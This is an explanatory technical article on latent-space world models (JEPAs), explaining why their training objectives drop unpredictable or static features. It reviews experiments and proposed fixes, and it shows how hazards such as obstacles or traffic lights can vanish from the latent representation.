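# Latent-Space Prediction and Hazards That Look Like Noise

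## What is latent prediction, and why leave out what cannot be predicted?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, often given an agent's action. A robot or driving system can plan by trying candidate actions in the model and carrying out the one with the best predicted result. Latent prediction trains a world model to predict a learned summary of the next observation instead of the observation itself.

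Suppose the training data is video from a camera behind a car's windscreen. A van brakes ahead, the road bends left, and a row of trees moves in the wind. Engineers could train a model on this video with a reconstruction objective, a training loss that rewards reproducing the observation itself, such as its pixels. The model then has to account for every moving leaf, because a misplaced patch of leaves adds about as much to the loss as an equally large patch of misplaced van. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts only a summary of the next frame instead of its pixels, and if the summary omits the leaves, they add nothing to the loss. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper he posted on OpenReview. *Var-JEPA* (2026) traces the underlying idea to work by Schmidhuber and Prelinger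 in 1993.

Latent prediction uses two networks, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a latent representation, or latent, which is the list of numbers that the rest of the model works with. The predictor uses the latent of the current frame to predict the latent of the next one. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built a small example with about 5 million parameters in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor, which also receives the agent's action. To plan, their system encodes a picture of the goal, runs the predictor forward over candidate action sequences, and searches for the sequence whose final predicted latent is closest to the goal's. The search has access to the camera image only through the encoder, so a feature missing from the latent cannot inform planning, however accurate the predictions are. Levy,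 Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) make this point about JEPAs in general in *Predictive Closure*.

### The loss and the problem of collapse

Levy and colleagues write the training loss in a form that covers most of the variants:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(X_t)) - f(X_{t+1})\rVert^2 + \lambda\, R(f(X_t))$$

Here X_t is the observation at time t, f is the encoder, g is the predictor, and the expectation runs over pairs of consecutive observations. The first term is the squared distance between the predicted next latent and the actual one. R is an anti-collapse regulariser, a loss term that keeps latents spread out, and λ sets its weight.

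The regulariser is needed because training can lower the error in the first term by changing the target as well as by improving the prediction. A reconstruction objective has a fixed target, the next frame the camera recorded, but in a JEPA the encoder f appears on both sides of the subtraction. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder gives every input the same latent, so the error falls to zero and the latent carries no information about the input.

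VICReg, which Bardes and colleagues introduced in 2021 and LeCun adopts, prevents this with two penalties, each computed over a batch of training examples. The variance penalty applies when the standard deviation of any component of the latent falls below a threshold, so no component can stay constant. The covariance penalty pushes the correlation between each pair of components towards zero, so the encoder cannot satisfy the variance penalty by repeating one quantity in every component.

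SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in *LeJEPA* (2025), is a stronger constraint. It pushes the whole cloud of latents towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the cloud onto many random lines and compares the resulting one-dimensional distributions with a standard bell curve. This works because, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold, the full distribution matches if the projections onto all lines match. A collapsed encoder fails the test because its projections have no spread. Maes and colleagues use 1,024 random lines and report that the number of lines hardly affects performance.

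Balestriero and LeCun defend the Gaussian target because nobody knows in advance which task will use the latent, and they prove that under certain assumptions this distribution minimises the risk across tasks. But *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) reports that in practice the SIGReg penalty can be small even when the latents are quite far from an isotropic Gaussian.

For the present subject, the more important limit is that both regularisers concern the spread of the numbers and are silent about what the numbers describe. A little arithmetic shows what follows. Suppose the regulariser holds the variance of every component at 1. A component that tracks the bend of the road, and that the predictor can forecast exactly, adds 0 to the prediction error. A component that tracks a fresh coin toss adds 1, because the best guess is the average and the expected squared error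 around the average is the variance. For anything in between, the component adds 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the best forecast and the outcome. If the scene has more features than the latent has room for, then swapping the coin toss for another predictable feature lowers the loss. (The sum treats each feature by itself. Features that help to predict one another can change the answer.)

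So a JEPA has a built-in pressure to drop what it cannot predict. Its designers regard this as the attraction of the method.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun begins by claiming that the future has many possible versions. The world contains other agents, some of them adversarial, and even its inanimate parts can be chaotic or partly hidden. A video clip therefore has unlimited plausible continuations, and a model that outputs only one cannot represent them all.

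A model that minimises squared error over pixels learns to predict the average of the possible futures. When a car is as likely to turn left as right, the best single frame under that loss shows a faint car on each branch of the road. LeCun notes that early video predictors did produce blurry frames, but he grants that later generative models reduced the blur by drawing one sample from the possible futures instead of averaging over them. Blur alone is therefore not a sufficient argument against predicting pixels. The stronger objection is that a model that must output pixels has to use capacity on details it can't predict accurately. LeCun argues that the texture of a carpet, the leaves of a tree in the wind and the ripples on a pond can't be predicted accurately over any long period without enormous resources.

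An encoder can avoid this problem by mapping many different frames to the same latent. If a thousand versions of the next frame differ only in the position of the leaves, and all of them map to one latent, then a single prediction is correct for all of them. The model can no longer produce the frame, but LeCun accepts this because planning doesn't require a picture.

An encoder free to discard things might discard everything, which is collapse again. LeCun therefore sets four training criteria:

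- the latent of the present should carry as much information as possible about the present observation;
- the latent of the future should do the same for the future observation;
- the future latent should be easy to predict from the present one;
- any extra variable that helps the predictor should carry as little information as possible.

Training balances how complete the latent is against how predictable it is. LeCun expects this compromise to discard no more information than necessary. He advises against generative models because, in his account, they can eliminate irrelevant detail only by moving it into an extra variable.

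Within a few lines, LeCun describes the discarded material both as irrelevant and as hard to predict. But a detail can be hard to predict and still highly relevant, and the four criteria measure information and predictability, not relevance. LeCun acknowledges at least part of this, writing that the architectures of the encoder and predictor implicitly determine what the latent leaves out, and that some way to bias the system towards useful content would help.

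In LeCun's driving example, a driver can accurately predict the car's path over the next few seconds from the steering and pedals. Over longer periods the path depends on other cars, traffic lights and pedestrians, which are somewhat unpredictable, but the driver can still predict that the car will probably arrive within a certain time. LeCun concludes that a hierarchy of JEPAs should use detailed latents for short-term prediction and abstract latents for long-term prediction. This is sensible for estimating the arrival time, but the abstract level ignores other cars and traffic signals, so the scheme is safe only if the detailed level keeps them, and nothing in the loss ensures that it does.

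### Dropping the detail or indexing the outcomes

LeCun offers two ways to handle a future with several possible versions, and they have very different consequences for a hazard. The first is encoder invariance, described above, in which the encoder gives all the versions the same latent and the model loses the difference between them. The second is to give the predictor an additional input, a latent variable called z. Despite its name, z is not the same thing as a latent. A latent is the encoder's output, while z stands for information about the future that the present latent does not contain. Each value of z gives a different prediction, so the model can produce a set of possible futures by running through the values.

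LeCun's example is a car approaching a fork in the road. The latents represent the car's position, orientation and velocity before and after the fork, but not the roadside trees or the texture of the pavement, because the encoder is invariant to those details. Which branch the car takes is also unpredictable, but LeCun keeps that uncertainty and represents it with z, which is 0 for left and 1 for right.

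The variable z needs a limit on its capacity. If it had as many dimensions as the latent, the predictor could ignore the present and copy z to its output, so every future would have a value of z that fits it perfectly. LeCun suggests making z discrete, low-dimensional, sparse or noisy. A discrete z with K values allows at most K predicted futures from a given present. During planning, the system samples values of z, predicts the consequences of its actions under each, and looks for actions with a low average cost, or with a low combination of average and variance when it should avoid risk. With k values of z at every step, t steps give k^t possible trajectories, so two values over ten steps give 1,024. LeCun leaves open which limit to use and how to explore the values.

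If z indexes both "the oncoming car turns across our lane" and "it goes straight on", a planner can prepare for both, but it can't prepare for the turn if the encoder has dropped it. Changing z cannot restore what the encoder omits, because z only selects among latents. For example, if the encoder gives the same latent to a road with a child on it and to the same road without the child, no value of z separates the two cases.

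Some systems omit z. For example, the predictor of Maes and colleagues outputs a single next latent for each combination of past latents and action. Other work restores z, such as *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), which limits how much information z can carry.

### LeCun's provisions for what matters

The JEPA is one module in a larger design, and other modules do refer to the task. A cost module assigns each state a cost, a number that LeCun likens to discomfort. One part of this module is hard-wired and assigns a high cost to situations such as being near fire or extreme heat. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs. A separate module, the configurator, prepares the agent for the task at hand, partly by priming perception to extract the information the task requires.

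These provisions only partly address the worry. The cost module reads the latent, so it can't penalise a danger that the encoder has left out. But every module in the design is differentiable, so corrections from the cost can flow back through the world model into perception. Training the encoder this way would favour keeping whatever the cost depends on. LeCun allows for such a flow but doesn't include it in the four JEPA criteria. He calls the configurator the "most mysterious" of the least understood parts of his proposal and doesn't specify how it would break a task into subgoals.

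His most concrete suggestion is an auxiliary objective. Engineers attach small prediction heads to the predicted latent and train them to output variables that are easy to derive from the data and known to matter for a class of tasks. In the driving case, one head might output the colour of the traffic light, so the latent would have to encode it. The method depends on somebody knowing beforehand which variables matter.

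A JEPA trained by itself gets no signal about consequences while its encoder learns what to keep. Maes and colleagues train theirs on recorded observations and actions, with no reward signal or task description, and they present this as the usual setting for JEPA research. The aim is a general model that can later be used for many tasks.

### From V-JEPA to the models of 2026

Meta built the best-known JEPAs. Its V-JEPA, from February 2024, learns from unlabelled video. Training hides large regions of a clip, across both space and time, and the predictor has to supply the latents of the hidden parts from the visible ones. According to Meta's *V-JEPA* (2024) announcement, generative models try to fill in every missing pixel, while V-JEPA has "the flexibility to discard unpredictable information", which improves training and sample efficiency by a factor of between 1.5 and 6. The announcement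 says such details, again using the example of a tree's leaves, are "most often unimportant for downstream tasks", but it doesn't discuss the cases where they are important.

For the much larger successor, *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder of up to 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor, which takes a robot's actions into account, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, enabled robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects, although the team had collected no training data there. Unlike the general form above, the encoder's training loss uses absolute instead of squared error. To prevent collapse, the method uses neither VICReg nor SIGReg but takes its targets from a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving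 average of the first one's and are not trained directly. The rationale is unchanged. Assran and colleagues write that the approach learns the predictable aspects of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, and ignores unpredictable ones, such as the exact place of each blade of grass.

Papers from 2026 repeat the claim with little change. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026), on learning from several kinds of data at once, states that the encoder "can discard unpredictable low-level detail". *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), a robotics paper, counts changing light and shifting backgrounds among the "stochastic visual nuisances" that a JEPA need not use capacity to represent. Maes and colleagues describe a JEPA as capturing the features most relevant for predicting future states, which is narrower than relevance to a decision. Some of the newer work mainly emphasizes efficiency. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes,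 LeCun and colleagues, 2026) dropped the predictor and trained a video encoder to give similar latents to different crops of one clip; it matched or beat V-JEPA 2 with 5.6 to 20.8 times less pretraining computation.

*OmniRAS* (2026) applies V-JEPA models to video of robot-assisted surgery and explains that latent prediction frees the model from reconstructing appearance it cannot infer, "such as specular highlights or smoke". The model can then use its capacity to represent the arrangement of instruments and anatomy. This is probably a good trade-off for recognising which step of an operation is under way. But smoke in the operating field usually means that an instrument is burning tissue, and it can hide a bleeding vessel, so whether smoke is irrelevant depends on what the latent is later used for.

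Papers also disagree somewhat about the value of detail. *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception* (2026) agrees that a model should not spend all its capacity on fine detail that is "irrelevant to the task or intrinsically uncertain", grouping the two categories together. But its experiments suggest that a network trained to generate video learns fine spatial and temporal detail that later helps it perceive boundaries, motion and shape. The same network was less accurate when trained from scratch on the perception task, so some of the detail learned through pixel prediction is evidently useful.

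### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually divide unpredictability into aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the model is trained on, and epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model would remove. Uncertainty about the roll of a fair die is aleatoric. If a driving model's training videos contain no kangaroos, its uncertainty about how they move is epistemic. Levy and colleagues measure the aleatoric part as the entropy of the next values of a set of features, given everything in the current observation. For example, a light that switches at random between two equally likely colours has one bit of entropy.

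LeCun lists the sources of each kind of uncertainty in more detail. He calls uncertainty aleatoric when the world is truly random, when it is deterministic but so chaotic that prediction would require infinitely precise perception, or when it is only partly observable. He calls it epistemic when the sensors miss part of the state, when the latent lacks information needed for prediction, or when the model has too little representational power or training data. The border isn't sharp, since a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van could be attributed to a partly observable world or to the camera's position. The entry on latents is especially relevant here. If an encoder drops a traffic light because its changes look random, the cars at the junction may become harder to predict. That added uncertainty is epistemic, and a better encoder would remove it.

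The prediction term of the loss does not distinguish between these sources. The squared error looks the same whether it comes from a die, from turbulence or from an event that occurred twice in a million hours of video. The standard examples of what a model may safely ignore (leaves, grass, carpet, ripples) don't help to tell the sources apart either. They are both unpredictable and harmless, so they can't show which property justifies leaving them out. A child who runs out from between parked cars is about as unpredictable as the leaves and takes up fewer pixels, but determines what the driver should do. The argument for leaving unpredictable things out of the latent assumes that what cannot be predicted does not matter, and no term of the loss tests that assumption.

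## Does leaving out unpredictable detail work as intended?

Most tests of the claim use scenes so simple that the researchers know every feature in them. They train a JEPA on frames of a small object moving in front of a distracting background, then train a small regressor, called a probe, to predict the object's position from the frozen latents. The results partly support the design argument. JEPAs do drop noise that changes from frame to frame, but they can also drop objects that move quite predictably and keep a motionless background instead.

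### Noise that changes with every frame

Sobal, LeCun and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. Each clip showed one blurred dot in a square over 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels. An action moved the dot by a known amount between frames, so the first frame and the actions determined the dot's position in every later frame. The team overlaid the frames with noise, either random pixel values or small photographs. The noise was either changing, with a new pattern in every frame, or fixed, with one pattern throughout each clip and a different one in the next. After training on 1 million clips, the model received only the first frame and the actions, and a linear probe read the dot's position from the predicted latents.

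The team tried two JEPAs, one using VICReg to prevent collapse and the other using SimCLR. SimCLR is a contrastive method, which trains the predicted latent to resemble the true next latent more closely than it resembles latents from other clips. The team compared both JEPAs with a reconstruction model that had the same encoder and predictor.

Both JEPAs located the dot well under changing noise. This follows from the arithmetic in the previous section, because a component that copies fresh noise adds its whole variance to the prediction error. The reconstruction model also did well after the team searched 100 hyperparameter settings for each type and level of noise. It did much worse with the settings that suited clean images, whereas the JEPAs handled stronger changing noise without retuning. Avoiding retuning is a practical advantage, but a smaller one than the design argument suggests.

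*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) reports a sharper contrast in a toy linear system with a high-variance distractor, called "Noisy TV" after a problem in curiosity-driven exploration. Its latent predictors, which output a probability distribution instead of a single guess, filtered out the distractor, but the distractor ruined the representations of the models that reconstructed observations. Huang likens reconstruction to principal component analysis and latent prediction to canonical correlation analysis. Principal component analysis looks for the directions in which data varies most, so a high-variance distractor dominates the result. Canonical correlation analysis ignores noise that never repeats because it looks for directions in which two sets of data vary together. The distractor was designed to be a nuisance, so the test could only show the benefit of dropping it.

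The most persuasive result for the design comes from planning. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) built a working version of the hierarchy LeCun sketched, with up to four levels, each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. In one environment, an agent moves through four rooms while a second dot drifts and jumps to a random place every 35 steps on average. Probes recovered the agent's position at every level, but the second dot's position less and less well at higher levels. The dot's drift is easy to predict over a few steps, but a longer prediction is more likely to span a jump.

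In another environment, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. The higher levels kept the robot's location but lost the pose of its legs, which the lowest level still tracked. A single-level model reached the goal in 18% of trials and a three-level model in 73%. A control model that planned over the same three timescales, but in one shared latent space, succeeded about half as often as the three-level model, so part of the gain seems to come from the more abstract latents. Zhang and colleagues found little of this selective loss of detail when the fastest feature changed less than twice as quickly as the slowest.

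### Two theorems about noisy features

Littwin and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, looked for the cause in the training process. They analysed deep linear networks, in which the encoder is a chain of matrix multiplications with no nonlinear step between them. They assumed that the weights start out small and that the features do not mix, so the network learns each one separately. In this setting, a JEPA and a reconstruction model end up with similar representations but learn the features in a different order. The order for reconstruction depends mainly on the covariance between a feature's value in the input and its value in the target. A JEPA with a deep encoder also favours features with a high regression coefficient, which is that covariance divided by the feature's variance in the input.

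Suppose two features both have a covariance of 1, but noise raises the input variance of the second from 1 to 4. Their regression coefficients are then 1 and 0.25. The JEPA learns the clean feature first, while the reconstruction model learns both at about the same time. Because the JEPA learns the noisy feature later, it is most likely to leave that feature out when training stops early or the latent has limited capacity.

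Van Assel and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction*, compared latent matching with reconstruction by solving linear models exactly. The data contains relevant and irrelevant features, and training uses two views of each sample, produced by an augmentation such as cropping or recolouring. They proved that neither method reaches the best representation, even with unlimited data, unless the augmentation varies the irrelevant features enough. When the irrelevant features are large, latent matching needs strictly less of this variation than reconstruction does, which makes it preferable.

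If we treat the next frame of a video as the second view (a step the theorem itself does not take), then noise that changes from frame to frame meets the condition on the augmentation, but a pattern that stays the same does not.

### A background that stays still

Sobal and colleagues found the failure with fixed noise. As the fixed pattern grew brighter, both JEPAs became unable to locate the dot, and neither the million clips nor the hyperparameter search fixed this. The reconstruction model still located the dot when the noise was one and a half times as bright as the dot.

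A short derivation explains why. Suppose the encoder f ignores the dot and copies D values of the background noise, so that its latent is

$$f(X_t) = s, \qquad s \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The pattern is the same in every frame of the clip, so f(X_{t+1}) is also s. The predictor g only has to return its input, g(s) = s, and the prediction error is

$$\lVert g(f(X_t)) - f(X_{t+1}) \rVert^2 = \lVert s - s \rVert^2 = 0$$

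VICReg is meant to prevent a constant latent, but it measures spread over a batch of clips, and each clip has its own pattern. Every component therefore has variance σ², and the variance penalty is zero if σ is large enough. The covariance penalty is also zero because the noise values are independent. The total loss is then zero, the lowest possible value. A similar argument applies to SimCLR, because each clip's background distinguishes it perfectly from the other clips. The latent differs from clip to clip, so it has not collapsed in the usual sense, but it contains no information about what happens within a clip.

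The same team ran a second experiment with three dots. The action moved the first, the second moved at random, and the third stayed still within each clip. The team intended to keep the controlled and stationary dots and ignore the random one. The numbers below are root-mean-square errors in each dot's position, as a fraction of the square's side.

| Training signal | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
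|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Inverse dynamics (infers the action) | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Supervised with true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The VICReg model ignored the random dot, but it also ignored the controlled dot, which an untrained network located better. The SimCLR results are harder to interpret. SimCLR's error of 0.193 on the random dot is close to the supervised model's 0.180, which suggests that the latent retained roughly where each moving dot started but did not track the controlled dot's later movement.

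Sobal and colleagues suspected that larger systems would behave the same way. For example, a driving model trained on dash-cam video might learn the patterns of the clouds, which are easy to predict, instead of the behaviour of other road users. This was a conjecture, and they listed their toy data as a limitation. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, later reproduced the failure with the SimCLR version and with a quite different contrastive model, which they trained on film of a real pendulum with added noise. In the moving-dot experiment, the error grew steadily as they slowed the noise, and longer clips did not help.

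### Predictable objects that disappear

Television static over a dot could be considered a contrived scene. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used three simple video games, including Pong and Dino. In Pong, the agent moves two bats to hit a ball, and a scoreboard changes when somebody scores. In Dino, a dinosaur has to jump over an approaching cactus and loses one of its hearts if it hits it. The team trained LeWorldModel, the small JEPA that Maes and colleagues built with SIGReg, on 10 million episodes of four frames each.

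They tried to rule out other explanations. They drew starting states and actions independently, so that a probe could not infer the bats from the ball. The true state of each game has six to eight numbers, not counting velocities, and the latent has 192, so it had ample room for the state. They also used large nonlinear probes to test whether the information was present at all, even if it was hard to read. In the table below, 0 is perfect recovery and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

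| Feature | Untrained encoder | LeWorldModel | LeWorldModel, tuned | Inverse dynamics | MotionJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: ball | 0.143 | 0.999 | 0.163 | 1.001 | 0.005 |
| Pong: bats | 0.093 | 1.002 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Pong: score | 0.115 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 1.002 | 0.004 |
| Dino: cactus | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.990 | 0.434 | 0.011 |
| Dino: dinosaur | 0.116 | 0.983 | 0.751 | 0.028 | 0.006 |
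| Dino: clouds | 0.535 | 0.248 | 0.059 | 1.075 | 0.037 |
| Dino: hearts | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.787 | 0.006 |
| Dino: sky colour | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.004 |

With its default settings, LeWorldModel retained information about the score in Pong but lost the ball. In Dino, it retained the hearts and the colour of the sky, but it encoded the cactus poorly and lost the dinosaur almost completely. The dinosaur's position was readable from the untrained encoder, so training removed some of this information. The error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 at 5,000 training steps, then rose to 1.0 by 20,000, but the training loss did not reflect this rise.

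These objects are all predictable. The games are deterministic, and two successive frames are enough to work out how fast the ball or the cactus is moving and where it will be next. LeCun's reason for discarding detail, that nobody can predict it accurately, therefore doesn't apply to them. Researchers call this separate fault slow-feature bias, because the encoder tends to capture slow features, which change little from one observation to the next, rather than features that change quickly. A model without this bias could still drop a random event, so fixing one fault may not fix the other.

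The hearts show how this preference can be a problem. They are easy to predict because they hardly ever change, and they change only when the dinosaur hits a cactus. A latent that encodes the hearts but neither the cactus nor the dinosaur is enough to predict the count correctly in nearly every frame, but it contains nothing that could be used to predict the loss of a heart.

Tuning helped in Pong, where a much larger SIGReg weight recovered the bats and most of the ball. In Dino, it improved the average over all features, mainly through gains on the clouds, but made recovery of the cactus worse (from 0.769 to 0.990). Karmann and colleagues had selected the weight by that average, which favoured a model that captured almost nothing of the cactus, the only obstacle in the game.

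"Slow" may not quite describe what the encoder prefers. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller version of LeWorldModel on a scene with two moving balls. A white ball bounces off the walls by itself, and a red ball moves only when the agent acts on it. The task is to bring the red ball to a target without touching the white one. Across pairs of frames, the team measured the rank correlation between the distance separating the latents and the distance each ball had moved. It was 0.40 for the white ball and about zero for the red one, so the latent followed the ball that the agent could not control. Planning succeeded in 1.1% of trials.

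The white ball is never still, so "easiest to predict" describes the preference better than "slowest". The correlation is a fairly crude measure because information can be present in a latent without affecting distances much. In Reacher, a robot-arm task, the correlation was close to zero, but LeWorldModel still succeeded in 85% of trials. The planning failure is more convincing evidence. When Zhu and colleagues added a small network that had to recover the objects' bounding boxes from the latent during training, planning success rose to 92.4%. This method is close to LeCun's auxiliary objective, and it also requires someone to choose the objects beforehand.

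### Why the loss allows it

An appendix by Zhang and colleagues generalises Sobal's derivation. They divide a scene into a background that is constant within a clip, a foreground that the agent controls, and distractors that move unpredictably whatever the agent does. They first show that a regulariser that constrains only the overall distribution of latents, ignoring their order in time, cannot rule out an encoder that captures only the background. VICReg and SIGReg, in their standard forms, are both regularisers of this kind. The proof assumes that a single frame reveals the background, that backgrounds vary continuously from clip to clip, and that the encoder can be any function. Under these assumptions, the encoder can map the backgrounds to whatever distribution the regulariser favours, including an isotropic Gaussian, while the predictor repeats its input.

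The second result concerns the smallest prediction error that any predictor can achieve for a given encoder f, written ℰ(f):

$$\mathcal{E}(f) \ge \nu(f) \ge 0$$

Here ν(f) is the variance in the next latent that remains even for an observer who knows the complete state of the world and the action. A latent that records a coin toss has a positive ν, and no predictor can remove that error. Prediction error can reach zero only if the present latent and the action together determine the next latent. A constant background satisfies this condition, but so does a robot arm that moves exactly as commanded.

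The theorem therefore explains well why JEPAs drop random distractors, but not why they lose predictable objects. Zhang and colleagues say that the errors on Sobal's three dots follow the order of ν. This seems only half right, because the VICReg model lost the controlled dot even though the action fixes that dot's next position exactly, which makes its ν zero, the same as the stationary dot's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't determine which zero-loss solution a model learns, and they attribute the outcome to the way training proceeds. Learning to repeat the input is probably much easier than learning the effect of an action.

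They also tested this beyond toy scenes by training single-level JEPAs with SIGReg on DROID, about 75,000 recordings of people operating real robot arms, in which the room, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next. To test whether a model had learned what actions do, they replaced the true actions with those from another recording and measured how much the prediction changed. The relative change fell below 5% in all fifteen training runs. In the final encoders they measured, between 0.8% and 1.6% of the variation in the latents occurred within a recording, and the rest only distinguished one recording from another.

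If every clip has the same background, the encoder cannot use it to tell clips apart, and SIGReg alone rules out any solution that relies on the background. This probably explains why LeWorldModel did well on its original benchmarks, which have fixed scenes. Karmann and colleagues put a wood texture behind four of those tasks, with a new crop for each episode. On Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel then succeeded in 4% of trials. Zhu and colleagues had measured 91% without the texture, in a somewhat different setup.

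### Training the latent to register change

MotionJEPA's remedy uses difference images. Subtracting one frame from the next removes everything that has not moved and leaves the ball, the cactus or the dinosaur. A second encoder turns this difference image into a vector d, and a small network has to predict d from the two latents z before and after the change. The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + 0.5\,\lVert \hat d_t - d_t\rVert^2 + 0.25\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(z) + 2\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(d)$$

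where a hat marks a prediction and the squared errors are averages. An encoder that copies only the background gives the small network nothing to work with, so the second term stays high. The last term keeps d from collapsing. After training, the engineers can throw away both extra networks.

The method kept every feature in the table above, using one set of weights for all the games. Its success rate across the four wood-texture tasks was 82%, compared with 20% for LeWorldModel. Prediction remained harder than recognition. The error for the cactus was 0.011 in the latent of the current frame and 0.243 five predicted steps ahead.

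These tests used deterministic games and static backgrounds, so they don't show how the method would handle random movement. A difference image of a tree in the wind, for example, is full of leaves because they move between frames. Sobal and colleagues had already considered feeding difference images directly to the model, and noted that this would discard any useful background.

Zhang and colleagues ran into the general difficulty when they tried a simpler way to encourage change, adding a reward, with weight w, for the squared difference between consecutive latents. By their calculation, the loss favours a feature over the background if the unpredictable fraction of its movement is below w. This fraction is 0 for an arm that follows its commands exactly, 1/2 for noise redrawn in every frame and 1 for a random walk. To be separable from the redrawn noise, the useful features of real robot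 video would need a fraction well below 1/2, but the team measured 0.51. A weight high enough to admit those features would also admit that noise. At the three weights they tried, the latents were no longer constant, but none of the models planned better than a robot that did nothing.

Inverse dynamics, which Zhang and colleagues adopted instead, trains a small network to infer the action from two consecutive latents. If the latents contain only the background, the inference fails and the loss stays high. As the tables above show, inverse dynamics lost the stationary dot in Sobal's experiment, and in Pong it kept the bats but lost the ball. This happens because the loss does not penalize leaving out things that the agent's action does not visibly move, and many hazards are of this kind. Karmann and colleagues got their best planning result, 86%, by combining inverse dynamics with difference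 images.

Contrastive JEPAs usually compare the correct next latent with latents from other clips, and the background is enough to tell those apart. Gulati and Nemenman instead took the wrong answers from other moments of the same clip. Every candidate then has the same background, so only something that changes within the clip can identify the correct one. Under fixed noise, the error fell close to that of a supervised model for both the dot and the pendulum. On the dot, the method still struggled when the noise took about as long to change as the clip lasted, though less so with longer clips. The method also requires each clip to cover a good part of the system's possible behavior, and Gulati and Nemenman have not tried it on losses that make no comparisons, such as SIGReg's.

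The proposed fix removes the incentive to encode anything constant within a clip, which includes hazards such as ice on the road as well as irrelevant details such as dust on the lens.

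## What happens to an unpredictable feature that a decision depends on?

The ball in Pong and the dinosaur in Dino vanished from the latent although both were predictable. The opposite case, an unpredictable feature that the best action depends on, is harder for the design argument to handle. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) is the most direct test of this case so far. It is a single-author preprint and uses very small synthetic images.

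Pendharkar credits a 2025 critique of world models by Xing and colleagues with identifying the loss of task-relevant information as a concern for JEPAs. The encoder computes the latent from the frame, so an exact prediction of the next frame also determines the next latent. But if the encoder gives a junction the same latent whether the light is red or green, even a perfect latent prediction leaves the colour unknown. A low latent loss is therefore weaker evidence of a good model than an equally low loss on the observation itself.

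### A coin toss in the corner of the image

Pendharkar sorts features by two properties. A feature is controllable if the agent's action changes it, and exogenous if the action doesn't. It is relevant if it determines the reward, and so the best action. For a driver, the car's speed is controllable and relevant, the radio's volume is controllable but irrelevant, clouds are exogenous and irrelevant, and a traffic light is exogenous but relevant. This section is about features like the traffic light.

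The main test environment produces 12 by 12 pixel greyscale images. A 3 by 3 pixel patch in one corner shows a single bit, c. The rest of the image is a sum of four wave patterns that shift by a fixed rule at every step, so the background is fully predictable. In the exogenous, relevant case, the agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the bit and 0 otherwise. An agent earns 1 at every step if it can read the patch, and 0.5 on average if it can't.

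A single setting, p, controls how predictable the bit is:

$$P(c_{t+1} = c_t) = p, \qquad 0.5 \le p \le 1$$

At p = 0.5 the bit is a fresh coin toss in every frame, and at p = 1 it never changes. The reward rule is the same at every setting, so the bit is always equally relevant. If the bit's two values are written as −1 and 1, the correlation between the present bit and the next is 2p − 1. By the arithmetic in the first section, a component that copies the bit therefore adds 1 − (2p − 1)² to the prediction error, which is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.36 at p = 0.9 and 0 at p = 1.

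All the models had the same encoder and differed only in their training signal. Pendharkar trained each for 4,000 steps on 20,000 transitions, with three random seeds. The JEPAs used penalties like VICReg's and, as in V-JEPA 2, took their targets from a slowly moving average of the encoder. Pendharkar also trained one of them, the reward-grounded JEPA, to predict whether an action would earn the reward. That prediction requires the bit, so this training signal favors an encoder that keeps it.

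With the bit redrawn at random in every frame, a linear probe recovered it from the ordinary JEPA's latent with an accuracy of 0.51, where guessing gives 0.50. Reconstruction and the reward-grounded JEPA both reached 1.00. The table gives the probe accuracy for all four kinds of patch. (It comes from a separate tabulation, in which the ordinary JEPA's result for the exogenous, relevant patch is 0.52.)

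| Training signal | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA given the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA that also infers the action | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Reward-grounded JEPA | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Supervised with the true bit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

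The reward-grounded JEPA kept the patch only when it affected the reward, as a designer would want, whereas reconstruction kept it either way.

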